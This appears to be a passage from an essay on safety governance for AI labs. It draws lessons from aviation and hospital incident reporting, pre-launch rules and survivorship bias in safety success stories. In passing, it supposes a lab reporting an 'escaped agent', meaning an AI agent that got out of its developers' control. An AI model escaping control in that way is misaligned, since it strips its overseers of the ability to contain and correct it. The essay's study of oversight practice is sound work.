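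Macrae argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospitals' trouble with incident reporting comes from what was "lost in translation" from aviation. The hope was that hospitals would learn as airlines do when a mechanic finds a faulty wire in one aircraft and engineers quickly check every aircraft of that type. But hospitals have no single manufacturer that can send out a repair, and a lesson about teamwork has to reach thousands of different teams. Hospitals also have far more mishaps to report. Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2011) warned in *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics* that rewarding staff for reports could swamp a system with trivial ones. Collecting reports is easy compared with investigating them and acting on them.

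AI companies resemble airlines more closely than hospitals in how they can fix flaws. A lab that finds a flaw in a model running on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, although it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that professional bodies collect reports of AI risks in a form that nobody can trace to a company. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written any given account of a near miss. With only six companies, readers could often guess which one had reported an escaped agent.

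Lewis and colleagues also explain why some doctors resisted. Surgeons who found equipment missing would adapt something else and call it daring, while their colleagues felt anxious. A pilot in that position is expected to follow a set procedure and report the problem. Doctors can see such procedures as a threat to their professional standing, and engineers proud of shipping quickly may well feel the same about a release checklist.

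In a joint briefing before a flight, each crew member hears the rules and knows that the others have heard them too, so a junior member who points out a breach is only repeating what everyone has agreed. An AI lab could do the same by telling all its staff, well before a launch, which results would delay it, so that an engineer who objected later would be citing the company's own rule.

Even a whole system of safety management is hard to move from one industry to another. de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, searched the health services of five rich countries for the kind of system that airlines use. Only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted one. Some aspects of safety in Dutch hospitals improved, but the way hospitals applied the programme varied a great deal, and so did the results.

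### The bias towards success stories

Writers on safety tend to choose famous successes, but a feature that all the successes share may have been just as common among the failures. Suppose ten safety campaigns succeeded, nine of them with a determined leader. If 90 other campaigns failed and 81 of those also had a determined leader, the success rate is 10% with or without one. If only 30 of the failures had a determined leader, the success rate is 23% with one and under 2% without, and the leader would look very important. The ten successes are identical in both cases, so studying them more closely can't show whether a determined leader makes a difference.

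*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that Boeing's culture encouraged irresponsible decisions, even though aviation is known for its safety culture. The industry's strong norm didn't prevent this, and a study of airlines' successes would have missed it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is less novel than many safety researchers assume, because in disasters such as *Challenger* and Bhopal people already knew of the danger and their organisations failed to act. If so, labs needn't wait centuries for statistics before they respond to a warning. But investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and few people count the warnings that came to nothing. The argument is a good reason to investigate an engineer's concern, but it doesn't establish how often such concerns prove right.

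Comparisons within one field are more reliable because they include failures. Intensive-care units in Michigan and England used much the same checklist, so the checklist alone can't explain why one programme seemed to work so much better. Four trade associations ran environmental programmes, and the one that attracted cleaner companies had expelled members. These small samples can rule out some explanations that a single success story can't. The AI industry's record is also small and includes failures, among them the promise to pause.
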